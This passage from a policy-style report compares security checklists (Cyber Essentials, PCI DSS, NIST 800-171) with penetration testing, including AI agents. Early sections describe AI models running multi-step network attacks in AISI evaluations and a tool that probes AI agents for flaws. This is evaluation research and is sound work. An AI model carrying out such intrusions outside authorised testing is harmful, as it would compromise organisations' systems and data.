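AI agents also give different results from one run to the next. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers who each rescanned unchanged code and got a different number of findings. A model picks each step partly at random, and a run has many steps. If a run has 500 steps and each has a 99% chance of coming out the same way again, two runs will match completely less than 1% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested several models three times each on known flaws in web software, and none was fully consistent.

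Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) measured the variation more thoroughly in *The History Is the Detector*. They had a small AI model examine the same 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, a widely used program for handling images, ten times with identical settings. Each run reported a similar number of flaws, between 125 and 147, but the flaws themselves varied. The ten runs reported 243 different flaws in total, and only 56 of those appeared in every run. Wu and colleagues also applied the Chao2 estimator, and estimated that this method could report about 302 different flaws in total, however many times it was run.

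| Who looked | Testers or runs | Average findings | Combined list | Average share of the combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (Lin and colleagues) | 10 | 6.9 | 49 | 14% |
| Testers without AI (Yu and colleagues) | 20 | 5.6 | 62 | 9% |
| Testers with AI (Yu and colleagues) | 20 | 15.3 | 104 | 15% |
| Identical AI code scans (Wu and colleagues) | 10 | 134 | 243 | 55% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. A larger group has a longer combined list, which lowers everyone's share, and judging places that a program has already picked out is a far narrower task than attacking a network. Many of the reported flaws in Pillow may also be false alarms, since Wu and colleagues did not try to exploit them. The difference is still large. Five of the AI scans covered 86% of the combined list on average, whereas five of the ten professionals would have covered about 57% of theirs. Five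 scans cost roughly $800, at about $161 each, so repetition is a cheap way to deal with most of the random variation in this kind of work.

Repeating the runs helps much less with flaws that every run misses. Wu and colleagues used an old version of Pillow, in which people had since found 21 vulnerabilities. Sixteen of these never reached the AI model, mostly because the system had no rule to select them. The ten runs together found four of the other five, so a hundred runs could have found at most one more.

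Human testers also have blind spots, but these vary more from person to person. Of the 13 aided participants who reached the internal network in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 12 got in through the same web application. Two of the three unaided testers who got that far went through a network gateway, a route that none of the aided participants managed to use. The unaided group also found 16 flaws that the aided group missed, one of them critical. At the university, ARTEMIS broke into an old Dell controller that every human had given up on because their browsers would not open its login page. But it missed the open TinyPilot devices that most of the humans found, because it could not use a graphical interface. A company that ran the same agent twenty times would have much the same blind spots in every test.

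#### Whole attacks

The newest models have improved quickly at carrying an attack through to the end, which is harder than finding individual flaws. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on simulated company networks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one of them, The Last Ones, as a chain of 32 steps that ends with stealing data from a protected internal database. A recent version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. If the attempts are independent, three tries at the first network would succeed at least once 94% of the time.

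An attempt is not expensive. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, cites AISI's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose best run cost about $80 and completed 22 of the 32 steps in ten hours. The simulated networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside, so they are much easier targets than the federal agency was. AISI also found that success rates rise with the amount of computing a model may use, so a cheap run may fail more because of its small budget than because the network is strong.

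Among weaker models, the choice of tester still makes a large difference. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older models 100 times each against a server with three easy ways in. The best model exploited all three in 85 runs and the worst in 25, although service outages spoiled many of a third model's runs. GPT-4o-mini got in by at least one route in every run but used all three in only 56. As with the ten professionals, the overall verdict stayed the same while the list of weaknesses found varied.

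Deciding in advance what automated attacks will try can make them more consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a system that looks for security flaws in AI agents by following a fixed map of possible attack paths. In five runs on one coding assistant, it confirmed 7 or 8 flaws each time. The Pillow scans show that totals can stay steady while the findings change, but the approach makes sense because the choices its designers fix beforehand stay the same in every run.

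Automation also turns the attack into almost a checklist. An agent that tries the same 200 things on every machine is cheap, and its results are easier to compare between companies. Those are the main advantages that supporters of baselines claim for them. But the agent loses some of what makes human attackers worth hiring, because it will not try a route that isn't on its list. Automation therefore most weakens the claim that small organisations could never afford adversarial testing. It weakens the claim about coverage less, because checking whether the backups work doesn't help an agent break in any more than it helps a human.

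## Cyber Essentials: a cheap checklist for small organisations in Britain

The low cost of checklists matters most to small firms, many of which have no IT specialist and little security budget. Britain has had a checklist designed with them in mind, called Cyber Essentials, since 2014. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, owns the scheme, and a company called IASME runs it. After twelve years, there is some evidence on whether firms that meet this baseline suffer fewer breaches, but less than ministers have suggested.

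### Five controls and two certificates

The scheme covers five areas:

- firewalls, which limit what outsiders can reach from the internet
- secure configuration, which means setting up machines safely and switching off services that nobody needs
- user access control, so that each account belongs to an authorised person and opens only what that person needs
- malware protection
- security update management, which means installing fixes for known flaws.

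*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, traces the list to break-ins at several large organisations that the centre's forerunner investigated. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack. Others suggested many more controls. According to the NCSC's brochure *Cyber Essentials*, officials asked whether each would make a real difference against someone attacking from the internet with publicly known tools. They also recognised that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive, and kept to five.

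For the basic certificate, an organisation answers an online questionnaire about itself, someone at board level signs it off, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Existing security assessments could be prohibitively expensive, so the NCSC chose self-assessment for the basic level, which it could offer at a fixed price. Only 1.1% of applicants fail. Many may fix their problems before they apply, but it is also easy to answer a questionnaire too generously.

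IASME's fee starts at £320 plus VAT for a firm with fewer than ten employees. Cyphere, a security company, checked this price in September 2026. A firm with 10 to 49 employees pays £440, according to Forensic Control (2026), which also sells certification.

CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) compares the latest government certification figures with the number of British employers. IASME's assessors issued 46,245 basic certificates in the year to June 2026, nearly 20% more than the year before, and 15,185 of the holders went on to Plus. The government's total of 61,430 counts the Plus holders twice. About 52% of large employers hold a certificate, compared with 7.4% of firms with 10 to 49 employees and 1.4% of the smallest. These rates are a little too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates.

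Cyber Essentials is cheap enough for very small firms, but hardly any of them use it. Certification is compulsory for some government contracts and voluntary for almost everyone else. In the strict sense, the scheme is a compliance baseline only for those contractors, because a baseline covers every organisation in a class only if somebody makes it compulsory.

### How the controls came to stop 99% of flaws

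The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Britain's technology department (DSIT) commissioned from a research firm, says the five controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit from the internet. The figure comes from *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a government-funded Lancaster University report.

The Lancaster team drew 200 software flaws at random from a public catalogue for 2013 and 2014. They interviewed four small firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality, and modelled each firm's network on paper. They worked out which flaws applied to each network, and two researchers independently judged whether the controls would deal with them. The team did not run penetration tests, because these might have disrupted the firms, which had no spare systems to test on.

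Such, Ciholas and colleagues later gave the totals in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*. Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls dealt fully with 95 of those 137 (69%), partly with 40 (29%) and not at all with two. The 99% therefore counts partial fixes as well as full ones. For 38 of the 40 partial fixes, the firm had to wait for the software or hardware maker to release a patch, and until then an attacker who knew of the flaw could use it.

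The 2015 report also concluded that without the controls every flaw would have stayed open on every network. That is close to true by definition if the comparison is with a network that has none of the five controls, but few real firms have none. In the government's evaluation, certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway.

Such and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on almost perfect adherence to the scheme, including prompt patching, and that they left out phishing, dishonest employees and targeted attacks. An expert quoted in ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* says many certified organisations still handle patching informally, so real adherence is probably well short of perfect. Patching contributed to the most fixes and access control to the fewest, but this ranking depends heavily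 on the sample, which came from a catalogue of software flaws. Such a catalogue doesn't include problems like an eight-year-old password, and bad passwords caused much of the damage at the US federal agency.

Real breaches are a better test because they include whatever attackers did. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 breaches and looked for points where a control could have stopped the attacker. They found that the five controls could stop most attacks at the start, but that organisations needed other measures once an attacker was further inside, including backups, staff awareness, logging and monitoring. The US agency had similar trouble with detection. The study's findings are still judgements made in hindsight, and a sample of only breaches can't show how often the controls work.

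### An evaluation that did not count breaches

The government's evaluators surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one, asking about their attitudes and behaviour. They decided against the obvious test, comparing how often certified and uncertified organisations suffer breaches, because serious attacks on any one organisation are rare and many victims don't disclose them.

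Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Organisations without certificates were about as confident in their security, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence. If firms feel equally safe with or without the certificate, their confidence is not evidence that it works.

For 53% of the certificate holders surveyed, the scheme was the only outside check on their security. The survey also reached 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, a much broader international standard, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that a short checklist can catch basic gaps that remain under a broader standard.

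A newer official study, the *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), follows the same medium and large organisations from year to year, which is a better design. It aims partly to link security practices to later incidents, but its clearest result so far on the five controls is that organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to improve their adherence afterwards. An Oxford University study, *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, concluded that nobody can yet measure the value of compliance scientifically or verifiably.

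### Where the 92% comes from

Ministers prefer to cite insurance claims as evidence of the scheme's value. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, then the cyber security minister, said in October 2024 that the government could "now prove" this value because certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Narayan (2025), a minister in the same department, repeated the figure in a parliamentary answer in December 2025, but he also said the government had no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year.

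The figure was already in IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) a month before Clark's speech. Anne W attributes it to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, an organisation with a turnover below £20 million that certifies its whole business gets up to £25,000 of cover, which AIG underwrites. An earlier version of the figure, based on claims in 2022, was an 80% reduction. DSIT describes it as a comparison with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate.

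None of these official statements gives the number of policies or claims behind the percentage, or says whether anyone adjusted for firm size or industry. These details matter because a rise from 80% to 92% means certified firms' claim rate fell from 20% of the comparison group's rate to 8%. The scheme did not become more than twice as effective in a year or two, so a few more or fewer claims may have moved the figure, or the insurer may have changed the comparison.

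Even in a large sample, firms that choose certification may differ from firms that don't. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and careful firms make 5 claims a year per 1,000 firms while careless ones make 50. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are, the certified firms will average 9.5 claims per 1,000 and the uncertified firms 41. That is 77% fewer claims, purely because of who applied. With these claim rates, though, selection could never produce a gap of more than 90%, however unevenly the careful firms were spread. Selection could explain the whole 92% gap only if careful and careless firms differed even more, so the controls probably prevent some claims.

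Certified firms also get their insurance free, and some may forget that they have it. The uncertified firms presumably bought theirs, which is unusual for a small business. *Insuring Resilience*, a government-published study of small firms, found that many overestimate their ability to bear a loss themselves. Those that buy cover anyway may have more reason to expect an attack, and would probably be quicker to claim.

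Some of the bias may run in the opposite direction. Firms that adopt the controls after a bad incident may be easier targets than average. Larger firms are also more likely to hold a certificate and more likely to be victims. DSIT (2026) reports that 69% of large businesses suffered a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 43% of all businesses. The £20 million limit removes most of the largest firms from the insurance data, but the remaining firms still vary widely in size.

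St James's Place, a large pensions company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get the Plus certificate, and later reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Those businesses did not certify on their own initiative, so their carefulness explains less of the fall. But the company had no comparison group, and the NCSC brochure gives the percentage without the number of incidents. The government has paid for 554 small organisations to get free help with certification. It could get much better evidence by offering places in another round by lottery and comparing breaches among the winners and losers.

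### The same money spent on certificates or attacks

A basic Cyber Essentials certificate costs £440 before VAT for a firm with 10 to 49 employees, so a government with £440,000 to spend could buy certificates for 1,000 such firms.

Penetration tests have no standard fee, but their price can be estimated from testers' pay. The professionals who attacked the American university each received $2,000 (about £1,500 at $1.33 to the pound) for up to ten hours' work. A normal test takes 5 to 10 days, so at the average American tester's $60 an hour, the wages alone come to £1,800 to £3,600. A testing company would charge more, to cover its overheads and profit. Forensic Control charges £2,250 for the basic and Plus certificates together, which includes hands-on checking against the list. ICAEW's *How do you become cyber certified* puts ISO 27001 at about £6,000 for the smallest businesses and up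 to £30,000 for large ones.

| What the government buys | Price per firm | Firms reached |
|---|---|---|
| Basic certificate | £440 | 1,000 |
| Ten-hour penetration test | £1,500 | 293 |
| Five-day penetration test, wages only | £1,800 | 244 |
| Basic and Plus certificates | £2,250 | 195 |
| Ten-day penetration test, wages only | £3,600 | 122 |
| ISO 27001, at the lowest price | £6,000 | 73 |

The same budget can cover three to eight times as many firms with Cyber Essentials certificates as with penetration tests, but most of that advantage comes from letting firms assess themselves. When an assessor has to test the machines, certification costs about as much as a short penetration test, and falling prices for automated testing could make the penetration test the cheaper of the two.

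Certification also improves security only at firms that lack some of the controls when they apply. If four in five applicants already had all five, the £440,000 would change something at only 200 firms, fewer than the 244 that could have a five-day test, in which testers nearly always find something to fix. The comparison therefore depends on how many applicants already comply, and no published figure shows this. Neither price includes the cost of repairs, which could easily exceed £440 for a firm that has to replace old computers.

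The certificates give buyers a common basis for judging suppliers, which penetration-test reports would not, because every applicant answers questions about the same five controls. In the DSIT evaluation, 45% of certificate holders took the scheme into account when judging a supplier's cyber risk, and 48% said a supplier's certificate saved them time on checks.

### Attackers who want one particular target

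Cyber Essentials is meant to defend against what its designers call commodity attacks, in which someone uses freely available tools to exploit a known flaw over the internet. The NCSC compares them to a thief trying front doors to see which are unlocked. DSIT says the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks. On this view, the 92% figure, even if perfectly reliable, would be irrelevant to a frontier AI developer trying to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

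Defenders of the scheme can point out that the five controls came from break-ins at large organisations by capable attackers, whom ordinary safeguards would have stopped. The red team that imitated foreign government hackers at the US federal agency also relied on an unpatched server and old passwords. A spy could very easily break into a developer that lacked these controls.

However, the NCSC's forerunner looked at the routes those attackers took, and a determined attacker might have tried another if one had been closed. At the federal agency, a patched server would not have stopped the phishing email. Simple defences can prevent most opportunistic attacks on a firm even if they leave other ways in, because the attacker can move on to an easier target. An intelligence service that wants one company's files will keep looking for a way into that company. The evidence from small British firms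 therefore supports requiring AI developers to adopt the five controls, but it gives no estimate of how much they would reduce the risk of theft.

Cyber Essentials applies more directly to the developer's suppliers. Such and colleagues point out that the attackers who breached the American retailers Target and Home Depot got in by compromising other companies in the supply chain. A small contractor with access to a developer's systems faces opportunistic attackers as well as spies, and few firms of that size will have a security team. The developer could demand a Plus certificate from each of them, as St James's Place did, for about £2,000 a firm.

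## Payment cards: one standard and uneven assessors

Cyber Essentials is voluntary for most British firms, but the card industry requires every company that takes card payments, whatever its size, to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Visa led the first version in 2004, and in 2006 it founded the PCI Security Standards Council with American Express, Discover, JCB and MasterCard. The council maintains the standard, which has 12 broad requirements on subjects such as firewalls, access and staff policies. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, in *Compliance Cautions* (2020), counted 851 separate controls under those requirements in the 2016 edition.

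The list applies to every merchant, but the amount of checking depends on size. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which every merchant fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and hires a company to scan its systems over the internet every three months. Merchants with more than six million card payments a year also need an on-site audit. For those with between one and six million, whether an audit is required depends on the bank or card brand, and smaller merchants don't need one. The Council approves both the scanning companies and the auditors.

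PCI DSS also requires penetration tests and makes merchants fix what the testers find, so it combines a compliance baseline with adversarial testing. For most online shops, though, the bank has only the scan and the merchant's own answers as evidence.

### What a common list buys

To take cards, a merchant needs an account with an acquiring bank, which collects payments on the merchant's behalf. The bank requires proof of compliance before it opens the account and regularly afterwards, and must prove its own compliance to the card brands. A bank with 10,000 merchants can therefore use a single result to screen out those that fail, without visiting any of them. It can also put pressure on merchants that are slow to comply. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that fines for non-compliance are common and run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the merchant fixes the problem.

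Staged attacks would be a poor substitute here. The cheapest approved scan that Rahaman and colleagues bought cost $250 a year, so scanning 10,000 merchants would cost them $2.5 million a year in total. Ten hours per merchant with one of the professionals who attacked the American university would cost $20 million, and the contents of the 10,000 reports the bank received would depend heavily on who had written them.

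But the bank gets these benefits only if a pass means much the same thing whoever awards it. Rahaman and colleagues used their own online shop to test whether it does.

### A shop built to fail

They built the shop from OpenCart, free software that real merchants use, and planted 35 flaws in it. Six of these concerned how the shop stored card numbers and passwords, which nobody can see from outside. A scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and the Council's rules required the shop to fix 26 of those to pass.

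The researchers then ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the Council's approved list. After each company's first scan, they fixed only what it insisted on and asked it to scan again, to find the minimum needed to get a certificate. All six companies certified the shop while it still had flaws that should have disqualified it.

| Scanning company | Flaws found, of 29 | Must-fix flaws left at certification, of 25 |
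|---|---|---|
| Approved, $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Approved, $250 a year | 16 | 13 |
| Two approved companies sharing one engine, $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 16 |
| Not approved, $59 a quarter | 16 | 16 |
| Not approved, $67 a month | 7 | 22 |

The last column tallies the item-by-item results, except for a firewall test that is hard to classify as fixed or unfixed. A merchant could pay $2,995 for a certificate that was easier to get than the $250 one.

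The three approved engines agreed on 24 of the 29 tests. All three found 16 of the flaws, and all three missed eight. The ten penetration testers at the university agreed far less often. The result supports the defenders' claim that assessors who look for the same things will report the same things, but these assessors were programs, and the experiment did not cover on-site audits by people.

Agreement among assessors is less reassuring when they all miss the same flaw. All six companies overlooked two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form, and none objected to the shop sending customers' login details unencrypted. The scanners did look for such flaws, since each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Four general-purpose web scanners did little better, and only one of them found either of the login-form flaws. Finding these flaws is work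 for a human tester, which is a good reason for the standard to require penetration tests as well as scans.

The engines also disagreed about which flaws the shop had to fix, differing on six of the 16 that all three detected. All six companies noticed, for example, that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which the Council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two made the shop fix it. The rule was already clear and the other four ignored it, so clearer wording wouldn't have helped in this case.

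The scanning companies may have had a commercial reason to be lenient. The merchant picks the company and pays it, so a strict company risks losing customers to a lenient one. Even the strictest company in the experiment mistook a harmless currency menu for a security flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite the menu to pass, which would have annoyed an honest merchant.

The Council told Rahaman and colleagues that it tests scanning companies on its own flawed sites and keeps changing the tests so that nobody can learn the answers. It also warns companies or removes them from its approved list after feedback from their customers, but a merchant that passed too easily has little reason to complain.

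### The same 17 questions for 1,203 shops

Rahaman and colleagues next wrote a scanner safe to use on live sites and ran 17 tests on 1,203 sites that take card payments. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more. About 14% sent sensitive information without encryption, and 9% ran remote-login software with known vulnerabilities.

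There are two reasons to be careful with the 86%. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed an official scan, because banks require one, but could not confirm it. The figure also depends heavily on whether sites verify program code that they load from elsewhere, a test that 63% of them failed. The published totals imply that between 43% and 66% of the sites would still have failed without this test. Even 43% would be a bad result for a scheme that is supposed to keep such sites from taking cards.

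The survey also best demonstrates what a common list can do, because one program ran the same checks on every site. None of the 288 sites from the top of a popularity ranking had a database port open to the internet, compared with 27 of the 105 from the bottom. A bank could act on that difference immediately. Penetration testers couldn't have produced the comparison at a reasonable price, and most of the sites' owners wouldn't have given them permission.

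### Reading the standard literally

Even an honest assessor has to work from the text of the standard. Stevens and colleagues studied what would happen to an organisation that did exactly what its standard required and nothing more. Six researchers went through three American standards line by line: PCI DSS, the tax service's rules for protecting tax data, and one of the electricity industry's security standards. They recorded every place where following the text literally would leave a security problem, and rated each problem by how likely it was and how much damage it could do. All four outside experts who advised the project had seen auditors use standards as checklists, although standards bodies tend to insist that nobody should.

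| Standard | Controls | Problems | High or extremely high risk | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 15 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electricity (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

PCI DSS has about five problems per 100 controls, compared with 26 or 27 for the other two documents, although one document may count as a single control what another splits into five.

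The outside experts reviewed 49 of the 148 problems, a sample deliberately weighted towards the riskiest. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 plausible and rejected three. A single expert reviewed the PCI DSS problems and confirmed 18 of the 20 he saw. The electricity expert confirmed only one of nine, partly because other standards in the same family help cover the gaps. Reading one standard on its own can therefore make a set of rules look worse than it is.

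Most of the PCI DSS problems were processes that the standard only partly described. Merchants had to fix what a penetration test found, but the standard did not set a deadline or specify who was responsible. The assessor who described the fines said that organisations often put the repairs off, then assign one or two people to them full-time for the last 30 or 40 days before an inspection. On that schedule, a merchant could spend most of the year with flaws that its own testers had already reported, which would make the standard's hybrid design much less useful.

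A few controls, read literally, could penalise the more careful merchant. If a merchant had automated monitoring for rogue wireless devices, the assessor had to check that it worked, but a merchant without it had no such check to fail. Stevens and colleagues rated this a low risk.

### What a pass leaves out

Many organisations do more than their compliance standards require. In *Above and Beyond* (2022), Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues surveyed 40 security professionals in American essential services, 14 of whom worked with PCI DSS. Ten thought that compliance protected their organisation adequately from most threats, 23 thought it did not, and seven were unsure. All but three said that their organisation had added measures of its own, most often multi-factor login.

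Past security incidents were a common reason for the additions, which 21 people mentioned unprompted. Only three said they were more likely to make improvements after a penetration test, but their answers fit what happened at the federal agency after its red-team exercise.

The sample came from personal contacts and mailing lists, so it probably over-represents people who care about the subject. Some of the additions may already have been on the list, since some standards are worded so vaguely that Stevens and colleagues could not tell whether they required multi-factor login. Still, two merchants with the same pass can have very different security. A bank can use the pass to turn away merchants that fall below the minimum, but not to rank those above it.

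### Whether breached merchants were compliant

Defenders of PCI DSS often say that no merchant was compliant when it was breached. The obvious counterexample is the retailer Target. Auditors certified it in September 2013, and in November attackers began a breach that exposed 40 million payment cards. Defenders reply that Target can't really have been compliant in November, despite its certificate.

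That may well be true, but it would be true of almost anyone. Before a breach, a merchant counts as compliant if it has passed its assessment. After a breach, investigators go through its systems looking for any lapse, and there are 851 controls in which to find one. Suppose a merchant keeps each control in place 99.9% of the time, and lapses are independent. On a given day, it has all of them in place with probability

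0.999^851 ≈ 0.43.

A merchant that keeps each control in place 99% of the time, which would still be impressive, is fully compliant on about one day in 5,000. Investigators who look hard enough will therefore nearly always find a lapse, whether or not it contributed to the attack. They would also find one at most merchants that had never suffered a breach. The survey of live shops found disqualifying flaws at 86% of them using only 17 tests.

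The claim is therefore close to circular. If a full investigation would find a lapse at 99 merchants in 100, then about 99 in 100 breached merchants will be found non-compliant even if compliance does nothing to prevent breaches. To find out whether compliance helps, investigators would have to examine similar merchants that had not been breached just as thoroughly and compare the results. The finding also has financial consequences, because a card brand may fine a merchant whose non-compliance led to a breach.

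A narrower version of the claim would be useful. Investigators could ask whether the attacker used the lapse they found, and whether an assessor could have spotted it beforehand. Target's auditors may have missed something, Target may have let its controls slip within two months, or the standard may not have covered the attackers' route. Each would need a different fix. If the official explanation is always that the merchant broke the rules, the Council will never learn what the standard fails to cover.

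The edition of the standard that Stevens and colleagues read required protection only for the part of a network that handled card data, so a merchant could leave its other machines unsecured and still pass. An intruder could then break into one of those machines and try to reach the card data from there. The Council's working group told the researchers that it had corrected this gap in version 4.

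### Copied reports

An assessor who skips the checks is worse than one who does them badly. In spring 2026, anonymous posts accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of achieving the speed it was known for by skipping major requirements. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the founders denied this and called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Delve also left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarising a TechCrunch report, says the company removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits, and that its chief executive admitted it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. He admitted poor quality but not fraud, and the accusation remains in dispute.

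The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, has described a wider problem without naming any company. It oversees SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a service company protects its customers' data. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that some firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms. These firms may give different clients identical reports, with the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The AICPA considers such work a breach of professional standards.

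AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) sets a three-year interval for accounting firms to check each other. A reviewer who opens a single file may not notice a copied report, because it can look good on its own. Under the new guidance, reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, should pull several files, often about five, and compare them. From June 2026, the AICPA also planned to contact review teams early whenever a firm does SOC 2 work.

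Identical tests are a warning sign in SOC 2, where each audit is supposed to fit the client's own risks, but PCI DSS scans are meant to test every company the same way. A regulator that wants to compare companies has to accept tests that are less tailored to each company's risks. It also has to remember that copied reports look comparable to a buyer because they give every supplier the same clean result.

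### Making two passes mean the same thing

Some of the unevenness comes from the text, and better drafting would remove it. Two assessors will usually agree on whether a merchant fixed a critical flaw within 30 days, but they may disagree on whether it fixed one promptly enough if the standard gives no deadline. However, precise wording goes out of date and needs revising more often than vague wording. One PCI DSS control restricted CGI scripts, an old way of running programs on a web server, but did not mention the newer kinds of program that can reach the same card data.

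Sampling needs rules as well. PCI DSS told assessors to search a sample of a merchant's systems for card numbers that should not be there, but did not set the sample size. Suppose a merchant has 200 systems and four of them hold such numbers. An assessor who searches ten systems chosen at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four, and one who searches 60 has a 76% chance. The merchant will probably pass with the first assessor and fail with the second, though both are competent and honest. Stevens and colleagues point out that card numbers have a well-known format, so a program could search all 200 systems.

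But the experiment with the flawed shop suggests the assessors matter most, since several of them broke rules that were already precise. Testing them is cheap. Rahaman and colleagues spent $1,198 on scanning fees, less than the university study paid a single penetration tester. A card brand could run a similar shop every few months, under a name no scanning company would recognise, and publish the results. The researchers could not publish a comparison of the companies because some companies' terms forbid customers to do so, so no bank can tell from the study which certificates to distrust.

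Auditors who visit in person are harder to test because building a fake retailer for them to inspect would be impractical. The Council could instead send a second auditor to a random sample of merchants, without access to the first auditor's report, and measure how often the two disagree. This would provide the comparison between assessors that the university study lacks.

None of this would do much for the questionnaire. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues found that an automated scan could verify the answers to only 31 of them. For the rest, a bank that doesn't send an auditor has to take the merchant's word. They found no direct legal penalty for a merchant that lies, only a possible fine from the card brand if a breach later exposes the lie. An American defence contractor that lies about its score, by contrast, can be taken to court.

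## US defence contractors: a checklist that can be enforced in court

The US government can sue a defence contractor over a false security score because the contract specifies which controls the contractor must have. A general duty is harder to enforce, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found when it pursued LabMD, a small medical laboratory.

### An order to be reasonable

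Around 2005, someone broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the computer of LabMD's billing manager. The program opened her documents folder to millions of strangers, and for ten months the folder held a file of personal details about 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and the following year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

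The FTC alleged that LabMD had failed to train staff, update software and run penetration tests, among other measures, and that these failures together made its security unreasonable. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that anyone had suffered substantial harm or was likely to. The commissioners overruled the judge in 2016 and ordered LabMD to run, for at least 20 years, a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

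A federal appeals court threw the order out. Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, accepted for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and had broken the law, but he objected to the remedy. A company that disobeys such an order faces a penalty of up to $41,484 a day, so the order has to make clear what the company must do.

Tjoflat imagined the FTC going back to court to complain that LabMD had not adopted some measure, "x". Equally qualified experts for LabMD and the FTC disagree about whether a reasonable programme needs x. The order never mentions x, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them, and the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could return for y and then z, until the court was managing LabMD's business on the FTC's behalf.

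He also described an order that the FTC could easily have enforced, requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. That is a single security control, and NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems has one much like it.

Despite the decision, a general duty of care can still make a company pay after a breach, but it is a poor tool for making a company close a particular gap beforehand. Courts regularly hear rival experts and decide whether someone was negligent, and Tjoflat did not question that. The FTC can also write rules that define unfair practices in detail. But most of its existing data-security settlements contained wording similar to the LabMD order's, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), so the ruling cast doubt on those too. *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment, criticises the court for adding to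 the confusion about what the FTC may do.

### A score out of 110

Defence contractors handle a lot of information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings. Since the end of 2017, their contracts have required them to protect it by meeting the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Since November 2020, they have also had to post a score for their compliance to a Pentagon database.

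The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets out the scoring. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it has not met:

score = 110 − 5a − 3b − c

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of missing five-, three- and one-point requirements. The lowest possible score is −203, so a contractor that meets none of the requirements loses 313 points. According to Ancitus, an online training site, a five-point gap could let an attacker take over much of the network or steal the protected data, a three-point gap has a confined effect, and a one-point gap has a limited or indirect one. A half-finished control usually gets no credit. Multi-factor login is an exception, and a contractor loses three points instead of five if only remote and privileged users have it.

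The score lets a contracting officer compare thousands of companies, but only roughly. A contractor that lacks three five-point controls scores 95, as does one that lacks fifteen one-point controls, although the first is probably much easier to breach. The weights also reflect officials' judgement about which gaps matter most, which could be wrong.

A contractor first calculates its own score. The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the contractor to give government assessors access to its buildings and systems if the Pentagon wants a closer assessment.

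### From 104 to −142

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, six points below the maximum, the equivalent of missing two three-point requirements. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) describes what happened to that score.

| Date | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports its own assessment | 104 |
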